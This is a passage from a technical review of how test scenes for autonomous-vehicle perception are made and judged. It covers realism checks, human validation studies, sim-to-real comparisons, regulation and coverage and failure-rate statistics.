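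If the labels are wrong, a reported failure may not be a failure. If the sensor data are wrong, the system did fail, but the renderer may have caused the failure. If the scene is merely very unlikely, the failure reveals a real fault, and engineers have to decide how urgently to fix it. Woodlief and colleagues use "conforming" to cover physical and sensor realism, but not likelihood.

The likelihood of meeting a rare scene also depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a car meets a lorry carrying traffic signs once in 10,000 kilometres. A car driven 20,000 kilometres a year will meet two, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will meet 2,000, so the fleet's perception software needs to handle them.

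### Guaranteed, measured or assumed

In the table below, "guaranteed" means the method cannot produce a scene that fails the question if its software works as intended. "Measured" means researchers have checked at least a sample of the results. "Assumed" means that neither is true.

| Method | Rules | Physics | Sensor | Labels | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based graph variation | Guaranteed | Assumed | No sensor data | Guaranteed for the list of objects | Assumed |
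| Edited recordings | Guaranteed for the written preconditions | Measured by inspection | Guaranteed outside the edit, measured inside it | Guaranteed for pasted objects | Assumed |
| Simulation | Guaranteed if a program checks the finished run | Guaranteed for motion, within the simulator's model | Measured in some studies, otherwise assumed | Guaranteed for position and class | Assumed |
| Generated images and video | Measured by inspection | Measured by inspection | Measured with image scores | Measured on samples | Assumed |
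| Pixel perturbation | Guaranteed by the recording | Guaranteed by the recording | Assumed for attacks, measured for some filters | Assumed | Assumed |
| Parameter search | Guaranteed for the written requirements | As for simulation | As for simulation | As for simulation | Usually assumed, sometimes modelled |

Among the methods that change what is in a scene, edited recordings have the most realistic sensor data, because a real camera or lidar recorded everything outside the edit. The evidence on whether the edited parts are realistic comes from people who looked at the results. Woodlief and colleagues inspected only the images that produced failures, so their false-alarm rates do not show how many of the 150,000 edited images were sound.

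A simulator records the position and class of every object, but these records do not always give the right expected interpretation. In fog with a density of 0.06 per metre, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps about 0.25% of their contrast. The simulator still draws a box around the pedestrian, so a system that reports no pedestrian fails the test, although no camera could have done better. Testers have to set the minimum visibility at which an object counts themselves.

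Generated video has the fewest guarantees, because nothing in an ordinary diffusion model forces the picture to match the description. LidarDM is a partial exception because it builds a 3D world first. For labels, the best result so far is from *ExceptionDrive*, where people accepted 97% of the sampled edits.

Pixel perturbation alters an image of a real street, so the scene already follows real-world rules and physics. However, a sensor would hardly ever produce an attacker's noise, and the labels can become wrong when a small change erases a low-contrast pedestrian.

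No method guarantees that the scenes it generates are likely to occur. Delecki and colleagues come closest by using a probability model of rain in their search for failures, but nobody has a comparable model for trees lying across the road.

### Does consistency with an ontology ensure realism?

Bozzato and colleagues add the general axioms of their base ontology to the solver's program and write that this "ensures that the generated scenes are realistic". This is true by definition, since they equate realism with consistency. It does not settle whether consistent scenes are also physically possible and likely, as the everyday meaning of "realistic" would require.

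Huang and colleagues object that the coverage and correctness of the symbolic rules limit the realism of such methods. Missing rules let impossible scenes through, and incorrect rules exclude possible ones.

For a gap in coverage, take a parking bay 6 metres long. A scene graph puts a van of 5 metres and a lorry of 9 metres on it. Each vehicle is on exactly one surface, as the rules demand, so the graph is consistent. A designer can close this gap in answer set programming:

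```
:- #sum { L,X : on(X,bay1), length(X,L) } > 6.
```

The rule rejects every scene in which the lengths of all objects in the bay add up to more than 6. It does not exclude a lamp post in the middle of the bay or a van that stands crosswise and blocks the lane, and each of these cases needs another rule. It is easier to place 3D models in a simulator and test whether any overlap, which covers most such cases at once. That test needs exact positions, which the scene generator of Bozzato and colleagues does not supply.

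For an incorrect rule, take their own example of background knowledge, that traffic signs usually do not move. As a strict rule it reads:

```
:- sign(X), moves(X).
```

The strict rule excludes a lorry carrying a stop sign to a building site. This scene is physically possible and not very rare, and it makes an excellent test because the perception software should recognise both the lorry and the sign, but the car behind should not brake for the sign. The earlier rule about parking has the same fault.

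Defeasible rules, which give way when more specific information contradicts them, are the natural reply. In a simplified form, the designer replaces the strict rule with two others:

```
:- sign(X), moves(X), not carried(X).
carried(X) :- on(X,Y), lorry(Y), moves(Y).
```

A sign may now move only if it is on a moving lorry, so the solver cannot make an exception without first putting the sign on one. The contexts of Bozzato and colleagues similarly allow an exception only when facts justify it.

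This answers the objection about the carried sign, which is an advantage over strict rules, but it does little more. Somebody has to think of the lorry before the solver can use it. The new rules still exclude a sign that a storm blows across the road, because the sign is not on anything. The designer could allow signs on anything that moves, but this would also allow a stop sign on a running dog. The exception also doesn't constrain the sign's orientation or size, so the sign may lie face down on the lorry, where no camera can see it, or be wider than the road.

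Defeasible rules do not measure likelihood either. "Usually" has no probability attached, and the system ranks exceptions by how general the rules are, which has little to do with how often each exception occurs on the road. The penalty for an edit does not measure likelihood, since turning a car into a rolling container carries the same penalty beside a supermarket as in a tunnel.

The prototype cannot produce the carried sign in any case, because it cannot put one object on another.

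Checking scenes for consistency with a set of rules is a useful filter, but it doesn't ensure realism, because a scene can satisfy every rule and still be impossible. If the rules are always true, the solver can discard any scene that breaks one as impossible. But most interesting rules about traffic describe only habits, and it would be better to have a person review the scenes that break those rules than to delete them.

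### Asking people about the images

Some researchers have asked people whether generated images make valid tests. The most thorough study, Riccio and Tonella's *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), is fairly old and does not cover driving. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task at hand. They distinguish this from realism, since an edited picture of a dog can look very odd and still clearly show a dog. Of the five questions, they tested the one about labels.

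One study tested five generators on three kinds of image: handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ordinary photographs. Two of the generators change pixels, two change the internal numbers of a generative network, and one edits the outlines of digits. Each generator produced images that a network misclassified: 100 digits, 100 house numbers and, except for the outline editor, which could not handle them, 20 photographs. Two people from a group of 220 judged each image.

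People recognised most of the images, but often not as the class the test expected. Of the house-number images made by the generator Sinvad, 90% were valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the expected digit. The rest showed a different digit, so the network's output may well have been correct. Across all five generators, only 38% of valid house-number images kept their label. For photographs, at least 83% of valid images kept their label with every generator.

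These percentages leave out every image on which the two people disagreed. They agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house-number images. The omitted images are presumably the hardest to read, so the true share of clear images is lower than the study reports.

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network trained to compress ordinary images into a few numbers and rebuild them. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. They report that the validators matched human judgement 78% of the time, which they call a good match.

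Their counts support a less favourable reading. People accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted everything would also match them most of the time. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the accuracy of such a program:

| Images | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | 70% | 76% | 81% |
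| Photographs | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Both people rejected 95 images in total. DAIV also rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29, all house numbers. The outline editor had made 30 of the 40 that DAIV rejected and all 29 that SelfOracle rejected. The validators rejected almost all of the editor's black-and-white house numbers, including 46 that people could read. They accepted every photograph, even some that people saw as a patchwork of unrelated parts. Riccio and Tonella explain that a network trained on such varied pictures learns to rebuild almost any texture.

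Both weaknesses matter for street scenes. Street photographs are full of varied detail, so a validator of this type may accept nonsensical images. It also rejects images because they differ from the training data, and Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases by that same difference, so a validator that worked perfectly would reject the bear in the residential street.

Newer studies ask people more precise questions. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets evaluators answer "unsure" and reports how well they agree. It also scores visual quality separately from labels, which is necessary because a cartoon of a street can keep its label without being a sensible input for a camera-based system.

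In *DILLEMA* (2025), people judged images altered with the help of a language model and a diffusion model. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports that 299 of 300 images made for a classifier kept their label. For driving images, evaluators checked whether particular objects had survived the alteration:

| Object | Questions with a clear answer | Preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 93 | 98.9% |
| Vehicles | 24 | 100% |
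| Pedestrians | 13 | 84.6% |

The pedestrian figure is 11 out of 13, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 98%. The pedestrian sample was the smallest, though it should have been the largest because pedestrians are small and their absence is dangerous.

A generator can also produce valid images more reliably if it varies them less. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes a generator that turns random numbers into images. Pulling these numbers towards their average makes the images more typical. With handwritten digits, the share of images that two assessors accepted rose from 44% (11 of 25) to 80%. This is a drawback for corner cases, because testers already have typical images.

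Automatic checks remain common because human judgement is slow. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists similarity to the original image and pixel distance among these checks. But an image can be close to the original in pixels and still have the wrong label, as the earlier example of the pedestrian and the faint noise showed. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes HiL-TV, an automatic validator that learns from a limited number of human judgements. The paper also includes what appears to be the first comparison of its kind on industrial data that two independent people labelled.

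All these studies rely on what a person can see. People are good at judging whether a picture contains a pedestrian but not whether a sensor would have produced the same noise, and hardly anyone can tell by looking whether a point cloud is accurate.

### The same street, real and synthetic

A more direct way to measure the simulation-to-reality gap is to rebuild a recorded street in a simulator and give both versions to the same network. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, did this for two urban districts in South Korea. They had a digital twin of each, which is a 3D copy of the real roads, buildings and terrain. The procedure has four steps:

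1. A program finds the recorded drive in the twin from the car's satellite positions.
2. It replaces every recorded car, bus and truck with the model from its library that is closest in size and appearance.
3. It estimates where the sensors sat on the recording car, by adjusting their position until the simulated vehicles line up with the real ones.
4. A diffusion model redraws the rendered images to look like photographs. It receives the rendering, the distance of every surface and the class of every pixel as guidance.

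They then tested three object detectors, all trained on real images from these districts, on real, rendered and redrawn versions of the same drives. The table gives mean average precision (as a percentage), a standard score that penalizes both missed objects and false detections.

| Detector | Real images | Rendered images | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
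| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

An engineer who tested FCOS3D only on the renderings would think it less than half as good as it is. Redrawing recovers about a quarter of the lost score for FCOS3D and DETR3D, and 15% for PETR.

Appearance is only one cause of the gap. Lim and colleagues scored the detectors on all three versions against the labels of the real recording, but the corners of the simulated vehicles' boxes are off from the real ones by 0.57 metres on average. A detector that locates a simulated car precisely can therefore still lose points. Scoring the detectors again against the simulator's own boxes would separate the two causes.

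A training experiment suggests that misplaced vehicles account for a good part of the gap. FCOS3D scored 6.9 on real images after training on renderings, 33.9 after training on redrawn images and 37.6 after training on real ones. Redrawing therefore closed almost 90% of the gap between training on renderings and training on real images. A car half a metre from its real position presumably does no harm in training, as long as its label moves with it. Good training results therefore don't prove that the same images are suitable for testing.

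With lidar, quite mundane differences can dominate. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) deals with sensors mounted beside two intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles, and with detectors trained only on digital twins. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) traces the score on real data to four differences:

- The twins contained no walking pedestrians.
- They had about 220,000 points per frame, while the test frames had 50,000.
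- Their objects were smaller and sparser than real ones, with tighter boxes.
- The Hannover twin was out of line with the real sensor's coordinates.

None of these requires a better theory of how laser light scatters, and simple corrections helped. But typically only a quarter to three quarters of their gain on the validation data carried over to the test data. The best round, whose validation frames came from the same recording sessions as the test frames, kept about 85%. An estimate of the gap at one place and time may therefore be too optimistic elsewhere.

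Both experiments used fairly ordinary traffic. Lim and colleagues show one edited drive, in which a car overtakes and stops, and describe it as exploratory. Most corner cases have no real recording to pair with the synthetic one, so researchers measure the gap on common scenes and must assume it is similar on rare ones. A snow-covered sign or an overturned lorry may depend on materials and shapes that the simulator has never been required to reproduce accurately.

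### Image scores and detector behaviour

Paired recordings are expensive, so many researchers use image scores instead. A popular one is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a neural network extracts from a set of real images and a set of synthetic ones. A lower FID means the two sets of features match more closely.

For the Korean streets, redrawing lowered the FID by 87%, from 101.3 to 12.7, but the detectors recovered only 15% to 27% of their lost performance. The FID compares whole sets of images, so it does not depend on which synthetic image corresponds to which real one, and a single missing pedestrian barely changes it.

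Images with a better FID can also be worse for testing. Lim and colleagues tried two other ways of guiding the diffusion model, SDEdit and T2I-Adapter. SDEdit kept the road and its markings in place, but its images still looked simulated and had an FID of 57.2. T2I-Adapter had a much better FID of 22.1 but lost thin structures such as lane markings, so its images would have wrong labels in a test of lane detection. Lim and colleagues consider SDEdit more suitable when labels must match the image pixel by pixel.

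In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) ask whether a network that gives the same answer on a real and a synthetic image does so for the same reason. A steering network might follow the lane markings in the photograph but a stripe in the sky in the synthetic copy. Its answers could still match, but the simulation would be useless for predicting how the network reacts to worn markings.

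They find the reason by looking for a small change to the image x that shifts the network's output:

J(x′) = (s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

1. The network's output on x becomes a single number s, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel is drivable.
2. The target s* differs from this number by 0.1.
3. A program adjusts the image x′ to make J small. The first term pulls the output towards the target, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages speckles.
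4. The size of the change at each pixel gives a map of the evidence that mattered most.
5. The program makes such a map for both images, averages each over a coarse grid and calculates the mean squared difference.

The evaluation used 96 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, three fixed perception networks, and synthetic images from ten versions of a diffusion generator. Three of the ten versions are enough to show the problem with image scores. SSIM is the image score, and the other columns measure how closely a network's outputs on the synthetic image match its outputs on the real one. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

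| Generator | SSIM | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to match its target images | 0.595 | 0.359 | 0.384 | 0.114 |
| Also trained to match steering output | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.106 |
| Also trained to match steering evidence | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.583 | 0.160 |

Safaei and colleagues classify the generators in the last two rows as visual failures, yet both produced better agreement on the drivable area than the generator with the best images. This may be because the network falls back on a typical road shape when it can't interpret the image, and that shape overlaps fairly well with most roads.

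Agreement of outputs also did not predict how much the evidence maps differed. On 60 further pairs from scenes that the generators had not seen in training, the rank correlation between the two was practically zero for all three networks (−0.07 to −0.02). SSIM did no better for steering and lane lines, but had a moderate correlation of −0.41 for the drivable area.

Two features of the experiment weaken the result. The SSIM values compare the generated images with computer graphics from Virtual KITTI, so they do not measure similarity to photographs. The evidence maps are also noisy, and noise alone pushes a correlation towards zero. For two of the three networks, a second way of making the maps did not reliably give the same ranking of the generators. In a control experiment, the maps did reveal a deliberately planted dependence that did not show up in the agreement of outputs. The maps seem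 useful for explaining a suspicious result, but they are not yet precise enough to certify a simulator.

### What regulators ask of a virtual test

Authorities accept virtual tests of automated vehicles if the manufacturer can show that the tools are trustworthy. The main text in the European Union is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, it sets out criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, in particular those from virtual toolchains. A toolchain is a set of linked programs, such as a scenario generator, a simulator and a sensor model, that together produce the results.

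One part of the regulation's third annex sets out the principles for this credibility assessment, covering its components and the documents that the manufacturer must supply for them. The European Commission (2026) amended the annex in March 2026. Among other changes, the amendment requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and other organisations involved in developing the driving system, so that the safety management requirements also apply to those organisations.

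The EU's general rules for approving vehicles, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), require manufacturers that use virtual testing to validate the mathematical model against the actual test conditions. The annex *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods* requires a physical test for this purpose. The manufacturer must also report any change to the model or software that is likely to invalidate the validation, and the authority may then require a new one.

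The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet what UN News (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria".

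A related proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual tests with track tests and tests on real roads. An amendment proposed in June 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also have manufacturers document each simulation toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

Documenting the scope of a simulator's validation would be particularly valuable for perception. A simulator may reproduce braking distances very well but reflections on a wet road very badly. Its validation for braking should then not be treated as evidence that it can test whether a camera detects a pedestrian on that road.

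Validation against physical tests is the strongest of these demands and the hardest to meet for corner cases. A manufacturer can stage some corner cases on a track, such as a lorry carrying a stop sign or a dummy stepping out from behind a van, then rebuild the same scenes in the simulator and compare the detector's output on both. This would extend the paired experiments to the scenes that matter most. At reasonable cost, a manufacturer can do this for only a few dozen scenes, while the simulator will produce thousands. The manufacturer has to argue that the rest resemble the validated scenes closely enough.

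The duty to report changes could be a burden for methods based on generative models. If a manufacturer switches to a newer version of the image editor that draws its hazards, all the pictures change. Earlier evidence that people accepted 97% of a sample, or that a detector reacted as it would on a real street, then no longer applies. A recording edited by pasting in photographs from a fixed set is easier to defend in this respect, because its pixels stay the same until somebody changes the pasting program.

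## What each method guarantees about coverage

A manufacturer that has shown its test scenes are realistic must still show that it has tested enough of them. Coverage is the share of a list that the tests include, so it depends on what the list contains. Engineers have listed combinations of scene attributes, groups of similar scene graphs and the neurons inside the perception network. They have also used probability to define coverage as the share of future driving that the tests represent.

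A test set can do well on one coverage measure and badly on another. The 150,000 Cityscapes images that Woodlief and colleagues edited contain a huge number of arrangements of cars and pedestrians, but they contain no night scenes because the Cityscapes team photographed in daylight.

### Combinations of attributes

Suppose that a tester describes each scene by five attributes with four values each:

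- road: residential street, avenue, country road, motorway
- place of the object ahead: own lane, next lane, edge of the road, zebra crossing
- weather: dry, rain, snow, fog
- light: noon, low sun, dusk, night
- object: pedestrian, cyclist, car, dog

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Testing them all would be possible here, but with ten more such attributes there would be about a billion. t-way coverage asks for less. It is the share of all combinations of values of any t attributes that appear in at least one test. For t = 2, there are ten pairs of attributes with 16 value pairs each, or 160 in total. Each test contains ten value pairs, so 16 tests can cover all 160 if no pair occurs twice. These 16 do:

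| | Own lane | Next lane | Edge of the road | Zebra crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | dry, noon, pedestrian | rain, dusk, dog | snow, night, cyclist | fog, low sun, car |
| Avenue | rain, low sun, cyclist | dry, night, car | fog, dusk, pedestrian | snow, noon, dog |
| Country road | snow, dusk, car | fog, noon, cyclist | dry, low sun, dog | rain, night, pedestrian |
| Motorway | fog, night, dog | snow, low sun, pedestrian | rain, noon, car | dry, dusk, cyclist |

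The smaller test set covers only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, or 25%. For example, a pedestrian at night appears only once, in the rain, on a zebra crossing across a country road. If the system misses this pedestrian, the engineer cannot tell which circumstance caused the failure. If it detects the pedestrian, the engineer still doesn't know whether it would detect one at night in fog. Covering all 640 combinations takes at least 64 tests, and a well-chosen set of 64 is enough.

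One of the scenes in the table is also impossible. A motorway by definition has no zebra crossings, so an ontology would forbid the pair:

```
:- road(motorway), place(zebra).
```

The rule removes 64 full combinations, which leaves 960, and one value pair, which leaves 159. Still, the minimum number of tests rises from 16 to 17. With only 16 tests, each place would have to occur exactly four times, once in each kind of weather. Each of the three roads that may have a zebra crossing would also have exactly four tests, one for each place. Only three tests would then include a zebra crossing, so it would not be tested in the fourth kind of weather.

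Seventeen tests cover all 159 permitted pairs if the tester splits the forbidden scene, which has a cyclist on a motorway zebra crossing, into two. One puts the cyclist in the car's own lane on a motorway and the other on a zebra crossing in a residential street, both at dusk in dry weather. Deleting the forbidden scene instead loses nine permitted pairs and lowers coverage to 150 of 159, or 94%. Without the rule against combining a motorway with a zebra crossing, a program would keep reporting that pair as a gap, and somebody would have to work out that no test can fill it.

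The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failures in several kinds of system and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of them, and none needed more than six at once. It is doubtful whether this carries over to a perception network, which has no written conditions such as "if fog and cyclist". Whether the network detects the cyclist also depends on the cyclist's jacket, the background and other details that are not in the grid, so one image per pair is weak evidence even when the pair is the right thing to test.

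### From ontologies to test sets

The ontology that supplies the rules can also supply the attributes. Zipfl and colleagues review several projects that convert an ontology into input for a combinatorial algorithm. Klück, Wotawa and their colleagues use an ontology that covers the road's slope, surface and lanes and the test car's position and speed. The algorithm produces abstract scenarios, and a later step fills in the numbers.

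Feilhauer, also covered in the review, divides each parameter into equivalence classes, ranges within which the system's behaviour does not change. A tester then needs one value from each class, or the values at its edges for corner cases. The specification gives these ranges for a speed limiter, but nobody knows them in advance for a neural network. For example, a detector may find a pedestrian at 40 and 60 metres but miss the same pedestrian at 50, where their coat lines up with a dark doorway.

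These projects deal with driving functions in general, but two others apply the idea to perception. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) let experts attach weights to the classes in the grid. A class's weight is the minimum number of images it needs for full coverage, instead of one. In the example without the motorway rule, requiring 50 images of every value pair would raise the minimum from 16 images to 800. Their method also accepts rules about which combinations can occur, and their prototype generates test cases for a visual object detector.

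*Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of the driving domain to design test sets with guaranteed coverage and to identify which images an existing dataset lacks. The paper tries this on an internal project and two public datasets. Identifying missing images seems the more valuable use, because it helps a team decide what to record or generate next and doesn't depend on assuming that a covered pair is safe.

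### Groups of scene graphs

The grid has room for a single object ahead, while a real street may have twenty. In *S3C* (2024), Woodlief and three colleagues describe a way to measure coverage with scene graphs, which can hold any number of objects:

1. A program turns each sensor input into a scene graph.
2. It makes the graph more abstract. For example, it drops the names of individual cars and keeps only coarse distances such as "near". A very abstract version might keep nothing but the number of objects of each kind.
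3. It puts two scenes in the same class if their abstract graphs are identical.
4. It compares datasets by the classes they contain. A class that occurs in the test data but not in the training data is a kind of street from which the network has not learned.

The S3C paper tested this on a camera-based vehicle in simulation, checking whether the network's failures fell into classes that its training data lacked. S3C separated the inputs that caused failures better than existing techniques did. Because each class is a graph, an engineer can also see what a missing class contains, such as a cyclist to the left of the car at a junction.

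Such a result needs to be compared with the inputs on which the network succeeded. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 1,000 test images, and 60 of the failures belong to classes missing from the training data. If 540 of the 900 successes also belong to missing classes, the share is 60% in both groups, so belonging to a missing class doesn't predict failure. If only 90 of the successes belong to missing classes, the network fails on 40% of the images from those classes and on under 5% of the others. Filling the gaps in the training data would be a promising remedy only in the second case.

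The level of abstraction matters just as much. Ten cars, each in one of three lanes and one of four distance bands, can be arranged in 352,716 different ways, even if the program treats the cars as interchangeable. At this level nearly every busy street is its own class, so almost every failure or success looks new. If the graph only counts the cars, all these scenes fall into one class, even if one has a car right in front of the bumper and another has that car a hundred metres away. There is no correct level, which makes it hard to compare coverage figures from different teams.

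Unlike with grid cells, there is no limit to the number of possible scene graphs unless somebody caps the number of objects. A tester can therefore say which classes a dataset contains, but not what percentage of all streets it covers.

Real recordings add a difficulty because another network has to produce the scene graph from the photograph. If that network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the scene goes into the class of empty streets, and the dataset appears to lack a scene it contains. Woodlief and his colleagues also applied S3C to public datasets and found both promise and shortcomings.

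The cost of labelling is another obstacle, and *SCOUT* (2025) describes a way to reduce it. A large vision-language model first learns from human-annotated scenes. A much smaller model then learns to reproduce the large model's outputs from numbers the vehicle's navigation software has already computed. In experiments on 90,000 real scenes, the small model kept most of the large one's predictive power.

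Some classes were reportedly far more common than others, and the rare ones matter most for coverage. If a kind of scene occurs once in 10,000, a set of 90,000 contains about nine examples. A labeller that wrongly assigns 0.1% of the other scenes to this class adds about 90 false examples. The class would then look well filled in the coverage report, although perhaps only one in eleven of its examples would be true.

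### Neurons

Scene attributes and graphs describe the street. Pei, Cao and colleagues, who built DeepXplore, instead proposed looking inside the network. Their measure, neuron coverage, is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where N is the set of all neurons, T the set of tests, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on image x, and t a threshold. If a photograph of an empty street pushes 60 of 100 neurons above the threshold, and one of a crowded street adds 30 others, coverage is 90%.

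The idea comes from code coverage, where a test that never enters a branch of a program cannot reveal an error in that branch. A neural network has no such branches because it uses every neuron to process every image. Only the size of each neuron's output differs, so a neuron that stays below the threshold is still part of the calculation.

Full neuron coverage is also easy to reach. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, point out that 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits activate nearly all the neurons of a small network. Later measures are stricter. DeepGauge (2018), for example, divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into many sections and counts how many the tests reach.

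Studies of whether coverage predicts failures have had discouraging results. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found no strong link between the coverage of a set of natural images and the number of them that a network got wrong. They suspect that earlier successes came from the search for images that cause errors, which usually accompanies the measure. A pixel attack causes both failures and unusual neuron outputs, so failures and coverage rise together even if the coverage target contributes nothing.

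In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests with and without the aim of raising neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects, use less natural images and produce failures concentrated on fewer of the possible outputs.

A more modest use of neuron coverage would be to decide which images people should label first. Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared methods for this on 32,200 trained networks in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*. Choosing the images on which the network was least confident worked better than neuron coverage. The evidence comes mostly from classifiers, so neuron outputs may be more informative in detectors or segmentation networks. But someone would have to show this before high neuron coverage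 could count in favour of a vehicle.

### Failure rates

Attributes, graphs and neurons all leave open how often the system will fail. Probability theory can bound this rate if the tester draws scenes at random. Let p be the probability that the system fails on a randomly drawn scene. The probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

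p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

A car in a city may pass 200 pedestrians a day, so even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean missing one every five days on average. The RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to traffic deaths. At the time, the United States had a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

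The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten images per second collects 3,000 in five minutes, but they all show one drive through one neighbourhood. Three thousand edits of the same 30 photographs aren't independent either. In both cases the formula still gives 0.1%, but the true bound is much weaker.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution the scenes come from. Suppose that 1% of the 3,000 scenes have snow. The system has passed only 30 snow scenes, which bounds its failure rate in snow at 9.5%. If the manufacturer moves the fleet to a city where a third of all scenes have snow, the overall failure rate could be around 3%, 30 times the original bound, and still be consistent with the test results.

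### Sampling the dangerous scenes more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing dangerous scenes more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If p(x) is the natural probability of a scene x and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the system fails on the scene and 0 if it passes. Suppose that the sun shines straight into the camera in one scene out of 1,000, and the tester draws such scenes half of the time. Among 1,000 tests there are 500 with glare, and the system fails 50 of them. Each failure counts 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.01%. With natural sampling, it would take about 500,000 scenes to see as many failures.

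In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied an adaptive version to a complete driving system, including perception. On a simulated motorway, this version estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling.

The method requires the natural probability of every scene, which nobody knows for most corner cases. It also concentrates the evidence on dangers that the tester already suspects. In the example, the system passed all 500 glare-free tests, but those passes establish only an upper bound of about 0.6% on its failure rate in ordinary scenes. That bound is 60 times the estimated failure rate due to glare, so 0.01% is a good estimate for failures from glare but a poor one for failures overall.

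### Estimating what nobody has seen

Recorded scenes can also be used to estimate the probability that the next scene will belong to a new class. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after an idea of Alan Turing's, puts this probability at about f₁/n, where n is the number of recorded scenes and f₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once among them.

If one scene is removed at random from a collection of n, its class is missing from the remaining scenes only if that class occurred exactly once. The chance of this is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes that occurred once. The next recording has nearly the same chance of belonging to a class not yet in the collection.

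If a collection has 10,000 scenes and 240 classes that occur exactly once, about 2.4% of new scenes will belong to a class not yet in the collection. A related formula by Anne Chao gives a lower bound on the number of missing classes, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once and f₂ is the number that occur exactly twice. With f₂ = 60, at least about 480 classes are missing.

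*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the question of when a collection is complete as a coupon collector's problem, in which items are drawn at random until every type has appeared. If 100 types of scenario are equally common, seeing them all takes 519 recordings on average. Real types are not equally common, and the number of recordings needed depends mostly on the rarest one. To have a 95% chance of recording a type that occurs once in 100,000 situations, a team needs about 300,000 recordings.

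All these estimates depend on how finely the tester divides scenes into classes. If every photograph is its own class, f₁ equals n, and the next scene is certain to be new. If all streets with a car form one class, hardly anything is new. The estimates also don't distinguish dangerous scenes from merely unusual ones. A pink lorry may well be a new class even though every detector handles it without trouble.

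### Complete lists and failed searches

Of the methods for generating scenes, only a logic solver, such as the one Bozzato and colleagues use, can list every scene that the vocabulary and rules allow. For the grid above, it would list all 960 scenes instantly.

However, the list includes only things in the grid's vocabulary, so none of the 960 scenes has a flooded road, a row of cones or an overturned lorry. A team could test every scene and report 100% coverage without learning how the system handles cones.

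A certificate of robustness to pixel changes covers every image in a tiny region around one photograph, including images nobody has thought of. Because each region is so small, even a million certificates would leave out nearly all street images.

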